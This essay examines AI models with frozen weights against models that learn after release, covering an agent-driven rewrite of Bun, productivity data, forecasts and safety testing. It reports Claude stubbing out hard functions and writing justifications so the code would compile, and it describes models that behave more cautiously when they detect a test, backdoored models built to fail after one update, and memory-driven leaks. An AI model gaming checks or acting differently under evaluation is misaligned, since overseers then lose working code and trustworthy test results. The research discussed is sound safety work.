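People have also used frozen models for very large programming jobs. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, in the language Rust. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explains that the original contained 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. His team kept having to fix crashes and leaks, often because the program released a piece of memory twice or never released it. Rust catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

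Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Before any translation began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory and recorded this in a second file for other agents to consult. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

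At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two more looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and they had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that code which looked plausible and compiled without errors would release the same memory twice.

The process went wrong several times. Copies of Claude disrupted each other's work until Sumner banned the commands responsible. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He preferred to correct the instructions rather than the code, because a change to the instructions affected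 every copy.

Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so they worked on both versions. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed every test on six combinations of operating system and processor. It had 19 known faults that the old version didn't have, but the team later fixed them all. The release built on the new version fixes 128 bugs in the previous release.

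The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do it, which makes the cost about $55,000 per year of engineering work, not counting his own time. Prompt caching kept the cost down because the system had already processed about 92% of the text the agents read.

A fast rewrite also avoids the delays that are common when other engineers keep adding features to the old version. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how these additions can stretch a conventional rewrite from nine months to more than two years. Sumner wrote that his team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing the same sorts of bugs.

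The project is good evidence for Lambert's view that context can achieve much of what learning would. The agents shared what they needed through files and instructions, and nobody changed the models' weights. But conditions were unusually favourable. The old program showed what every part of the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could detect mistakes. Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days and worked out what to change when they failed, so by Hou and colleagues' standard he did much of the learning.

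### What still needs a person

The work of Google DeepMind's engineers gives a better idea of everyday programming. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that in October 2026, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His account is compatible with the 88%, because an AI can help with nearly every change and still need a person for most of them. It is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant speed-up, unless much had changed in a few weeks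 or the two statements used different measures.

At Anthropic, Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) quotes the team as saying that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) reports that code review is the next bottleneck at companies that write code with agents.

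A standard formula explains why faster writing may bring only a modest overall gain. If writing takes up a share $w$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-w) + w/k}$$

Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and AI makes that part ten times as fast. Her work as a whole becomes only 1.56 times as fast, and even instant code writing would make it only 1.67 times as fast. If the tenfold speedup produces extra code that makes the rest of her job take a quarter longer, her work as a whole becomes only 1.27 times as fast.

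Companies could also have AI do the checking, as Sumner partly did, but this is riskier without automatic tests. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its results matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8%, compared with 8.3% for people.

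GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how this can happen. Its realistic picture of the room came from an image generator, but the 3D model it should have shown was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program and looking around, and agents are still poor at operating such programs. The judge still ranked the AI models nearly correctly, so a company could use one like it to choose between AI models, but not to decide whether a particular design is ready for a client.

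### Memory, integration and adoption

These gains have not yet had a clear effect on the US economy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

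Slow adoption could explain much of this. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of past forecasts, puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 at 5.7%. If all tasks took equally long and AI cut the time for these by a third, total working time would fall by only 1.9%. AI could therefore greatly help the people who used it and still have a small effect on national statistics. The share has probably risen since, but it would have to rise several-fold before the savings became easy to see.

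Anthropic's trial with social scientists showed that cheaper access to AI doesn't necessarily lead to heavy use. People who choose to use AI heavily may also have been more productive to begin with, so the gap between heavy and ordinary users doesn't reliably show how much ordinary users would gain by using AI the way heavy users do.

Poor integration has a measurable cost too. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 analyses, covers a tournament in autumn 2025 in which programs built on language models predicted real events. The five best programs with a good harness beat the same kind of model without one by 5 to 11 points a question. The models themselves were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so

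$$\text{value of the harness} = \frac{5 \text{ to } 11 \text{ points}}{0.9 \text{ points a month}} \approx 6 \text{ to } 12 \text{ months}$$

The summary estimates that supporting software adds as much as about nine months of progress in models, so a company that uses a model without it gets results that a competitor with it could have had nine months earlier. The estimate is based on the five best programs, so typical supporting software probably adds less. Experiments with automatically improved prompts also confirmed that the choice of model mattered most.

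The effect of missing memory is harder to measure, but the freelance projects provide some indirect evidence. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly on projects that take a professional longer. Those rates should have fallen if agents failed mainly because they lost track of what they had learned. The agents could not do some jobs that take a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game, yet they could finish some art and programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours. Weak perception and clumsy use of software seem to explain these failures better than forgetting does.

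Forgetting should be a bigger problem when an agent works repeatedly for the same employer, which neither the freelance projects nor the Bun rewrite tested. A company may have to explain its preferences, exceptions and past mistakes again and again, and some companies may decide the agent isn't worth the trouble. The lack of memory would then show up in the statistics as slow adoption, so the measured effects of adoption and integration don't show that the effect of memory is small.

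State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model. An agent that failed at 40% of new tasks on its first day would have to fail at no more than 20% a month later. State of AI Report will grade the prediction in 2027.

### Forecasts against the record

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

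| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
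| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Not yet large (most forecasters) | Not yet large |

Forecasters mostly underestimated what models would be able to do and what customers would pay for them, but they were right about the wider economy. Todd had written that most of it would "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

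Another group of forecasters was more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the group's median forecasts came close. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where models beat the forecast by 20 percentage points. Todd explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

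He also regrets treating equal percentage-point gains as equally hard. He now has in mind a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%. By that measure, the best score on the Remote Labor Index doubled four times in 13 months. Fable 5.2's score can double only once more before reaching 100%, so this pace can't last long on this scale.

Patel made forecasts about jobs, which benchmarks test only partly. He gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes by 2028. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him they expected that an AI could do a person's taxes from start to finish by the end of 2026. Patel was sceptical because each practice attempt would take a long time and developers had little recorded computer use to train on.

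AI agents improved at using computers faster than most forecasters expected. On OSWorld, a test of simple tasks in ordinary programs, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over the period that Epoch AI examined, against a median forecast of 60%. That supports Patel's critics. But in July 2026 the Center for AI Safety still counted operating professional software among the agents' weakest skills, and chasing invoices for a week is much harder than a simple task, so Patel's date of 2028 still looks reasonable.

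Ryan Greenblatt argued that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back in programming, and his view has held up well. His example was work that takes people three hours. By April 2026, better models could complete tasks of that length 80% of the time, by the measure Todd uses, even though their weights were still frozen after release.

The record can't settle the argument between Patel, Bricken and Mowshowitz about what would have happened if progress had stopped in 2025. Developers kept releasing better models, and companies had little reason to spend years adapting their work to an old one.

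## What learning after release would change for safety testing

Frozen weights also matter for safety testing. If a government institute tests whether a frozen model can help someone make biological weapons, its report stays accurate until the next version comes out. If the weights changed with use, the report would soon be out of date because the model in use would no longer be the one the institute tested.

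The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that learning after release would undermine most current safety testing, because a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Further learning could therefore make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, just as it can erase an old skill.

The initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then changes over six months of learning from its users, without any need for an attacker. It becomes better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it for good reasons. Other users object when it refuses a request, and because most of them have a legitimate purpose, it learns to give way. It may also learn to recognise the formal phrasing of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one.

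Nathan Lambert, who expects models to learn mainly through better context, gave a related warning in Interconnects, telling readers to be wary of wanting end-to-end reinforcement learning "when you're part of the environment". A model trained directly on each user's reactions would learn to do whatever gets a good reaction. If the newsletter editor responded warmly to praise, her assistant might learn to praise weak drafts.

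*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares learning after release to the way jobs change people. For example, someone who bills by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time. Before release, a developer can leave out training tasks that teach bad habits, but it can't choose the work customers will give the model afterwards.

### Would early training in human values last?

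In a Davos session that Digital Watch transcribed, the moderator asked Yejin Choi whether a model that learned constantly from billions of people would create new kinds of problems. Choi thought that unlimited learning was far off. Yoshua Bengio said that once a system had changed enough, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

Choi hoped that an AI trained to understand human norms and values "from day one" would build everything else on top of them. Bengio then asked about reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. An AI could understand human values and still have learned to pursue something slightly different. Choi replied that people don't pursue a single reward all their lives. She wanted an AI to balance several values and leave unclear decisions to humans.

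Bengio's point holds even if Choi's hope turns out to be right. Choi was describing the AI she wants, and a tester would still need a way to check that a particular system had remained like that after a year of learning.

Some evidence supports her hope. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes work by Tice and co-authors, who trained models on invented documents about AI. Documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, and documents about well-behaved AI might have the opposite effect. But Tice and co-authors didn't test whether the effects persist through the later training that leading models go through.

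*SafeAnchor* (2026) cites a finding that further fine-tuning tends to pull models back towards the behaviour they had after pretraining, more strongly in larger models. If so, norms learned during pretraining may last longer than norms added afterwards. That would favour Choi's approach and be a problem for safety training that comes late, as much of it now does.

### Experiments on changed weights

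*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can compromise a model's safety. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, weakens it. *SafeAnchor* argues that training on one field after another compounds the loss of safety.

In the experiments on sample selection, the examples that changed the weights most caused the most loss of safety. Leaving those examples out preserved much more of the models' safety, and the models still learned their new tasks competitively. This fits the evidence from self-distillation that models forget less when they train on text similar to their own output.

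A company could test a model again after every update. Testing it only beforehand can't guarantee what an update will do, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved. A network with two weights in a row shows why:

$$y = w_2 w_1 x$$

Suppose one model has weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$, while another has 10 and 0.1. Both return exactly the number they receive, so no set of questions could tell them apart. Now train each for one step to output 2 when the input is 1. The standard rule changes each weight in proportion to the other one:

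$$\Delta w_1 = \eta\,(2-y)\,w_2 \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta\,(2-y)\,w_1$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, the results are very different.

| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

A large network has far more ways than a small one to rearrange its weights without changing any answer. Bakman and colleagues proved that someone could arrange the weights so that one training step on a harmless example makes the model give a chosen forbidden answer. Larger networks can hide more bad behaviour this way.

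They also built language models like this, training each one to behave well before any update and to misbehave after one update on unrelated, harmless text. The models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, then failed them after the update. The experiment shows that testers who see only a model's answers can't rule out this kind of fragility. Because the team sabotaged these models deliberately, it doesn't show that ordinary models are this fragile.

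### Frozen models can change too

A system's abilities can change even when its weights stay fixed. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness than in another, so testers who had only the weaker harness would have badly underestimated it. If a government halted all training, developers could still build better harnesses and users could accumulate useful notes, so abilities would probably keep rising for some time.

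Rules based on thresholds of training computation would miss these gains. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use such thresholds. He worries that they will become less reliable if models gain abilities through training during use. Abilities that come from a harness raise the same problem.

Memory can also make a frozen model less safe. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave AI office assistants a series of harmless tasks at an invented medical practice and an invented university registrar's office, about 4,000 interactions each. After every 200 interactions, they made the same 40 test requests without saving them to the assistant's memory, and made each request to the same model with no memory. They counted a violation only if the assistant answered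 unsafely with memory and safely without it, and the unsafe content came from memory.

Violations generally became more common as memories accumulated. The rate reached 30% to 50% of the test requests with memory systems that search widely through old records, but stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, with a system that favours recent material. These rates are much higher than ordinary work would produce, because the team chose requests that had caused trouble in a trial run. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

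Summaries caused some of the trouble. In one case, emails listed severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The memory system summarised these amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which wasn't in any of the emails.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. Each of 20 routine programming jobs involved a note the agent had written earlier, and following the note carelessly would reveal a password. The team added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes, which an agent writing 1,000 tokens of notes a day would accumulate in 20 working days. In all seven combinations of model and software, agents leaked passwords more often as the notes grew, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4 leaked passwords in 10% of jobs on one platform and 30% on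 another.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested agents whose memories contained misleading entries and found that the agents became substantially less safe when biased feedback shaped those memories. Fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how it can happen without an attacker, when agents save answers that earned good feedback and reuse them for similar requests. The coding assistant that learns to give way when users object could therefore learn the same habit from its saved notes.

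### Reading and undoing what a system has learned

Notes are still much easier to correct than weights. The small removable adapters that some companies train fall in between.

| | Text notes | Adapter | Main weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read what it learned | Usually possible | No reliable method | No reliable method |
| Remove one lesson | Delete the note | No reliable method | No reliable method |
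| Remove everything | Empty the folder | Detach the adapter | Restore an earlier copy |

Restoring an earlier copy of the weights also removes everything useful the model has learned since. The Oxford initiative says nobody knows how to reliably remove a single harmful lesson from the weights, and compares doing so to brain surgery.

But reading the notes doesn't always reveal the danger. In the password experiment, each added note was harmless, and the risk came from their accumulation. Deleting a note may also leave behind a summary based on it. And memory isn't always readable text. Astra's better harness, for example, also preserved the model's hidden reasoning.

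Text is also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent could spread by copying the files that define its personality and starting new agents with them, without stealing any weights. It still considers unreadable memories shared among many copies of a model more dangerous.

Stored notes have the advantage that software can check them before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examined each request together with the memories retrieved for it. It caught 97% to 98% of violations in advance, but its published scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. A company could have the model answer without its memory after a warning, but this would be a nuisance if it happened often.

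### Testing something that keeps changing

The Oxford initiative offers several proposals, none of which it considers fully developed. A regulator could require a deployed model to stay within a measured distance of the version that testers examined, and order new tests if it moved further. However, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* cites research in which safety collapsed suddenly once the weights crossed a boundary. The limit would work only if the measure showed how close the model was to that boundary.

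Developers could also keep detailed logs of what a model learned after release, which would help investigators after an accident but might not reveal a problem in advance. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Owain Evans described training a model on innocuous facts about a person, such as their favourite soup or composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began identifying as him, although the training data would have passed even a thorough safety audit.

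Another proposal is to store safety behaviour in a stable part of the network and new learning in a separate part. Samsung's widened Llama models show that a developer can protect part of a network completely, although those models then learned less Korean. Protecting the safety behaviour might not be enough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that learning could change what a model counts as harm or deception. A rule against deception would then have different effects even if the rule stayed the same.

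The initiative also suggests continuous certification, in which regulators monitor a model's behaviour while people use it. If the model learned from the tests too, it might learn to pass them without becoming safer. Pausing its learning during each test would prevent this, but the number of tests could be enormous. The slides for *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), a talk at a conference on continual learning, include a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that keeps learning. If each model changed daily, there would be 182,500 versions a year to test.

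Pacchiardi and colleagues would therefore test how a system learns, even if it learns only through notes. Before release, evaluators would put the system through long periods of simulated use and pause its learning at intervals to test it. They would use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a system will change after release. If the predictions became unreliable, the developer could pause or reverse the learning.

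These predictions may be hard to make. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. They also warn that tiny differences in experience could grow until long-range prediction became impossible, as happens with weather. Even if every system behaved well in a simulation, a different sequence of events might still lead to bad behaviour.

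The Oxford initiative is more hopeful about tests that look inside the network. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced a model's refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates. This might reveal damage before the model's answers changed. In the two-weight example, anyone who could see the weights could tell that the models were different. But current methods for studying a network's internals are designed for networks that stay the same, so researchers would need new ones to follow a network as it learns.

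A company could avoid much of the problem by keeping its learning model in-house and regularly releasing frozen, tested copies. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as plausible. Customers would get a model whose test results still applied, but they could teach it their own jobs only through notes. The company's staff would still work with a model that kept changing.

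### When a changed model needs new tests

The EU has a fairly specific rule on retesting, in a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code covers the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that follows it must update its risk report if it has reason to think that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". Examples include "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (more computation while the model is in use). Changes in how other software uses the model also count, so the rule can apply to a frozen model with a new harness.

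If the company deliberately changes a model, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

It is harder to say how the rule would apply to a model that learns from its users. Cursor updates its autocomplete model several times a day, according to Wilf-Townsend, and no company could do a full risk assessment of a leading general model that often. If the rule did not count such learning as a deliberate change, the company would only have to update its report within a reasonable time. Much would depend on how large a change must be to count as material.

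The code is also meant to anticipate improvements. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that testers must use the best available methods to bring out a model's abilities, which can include fine-tuning, extra tools and better supporting software. This should reduce surprises from existing supporting software, but testers can't try software that hasn't been invented yet.

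Anthropic's safety policy used to require full testing after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of fine-tuning, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Anthropic substantially revised the policy on 24 February 2026. It now calls for risk reports every three to six months, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*. A model that updated its weights every night would go through about 90 versions between reports, even at the three-month interval.

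Wilf-Townsend also asks who should be liable when a model changes while a customer is using it. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it in ways that unintentionally teach it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is probably the least able to detect it. The developer has the expertise but may no longer control what the model learns.
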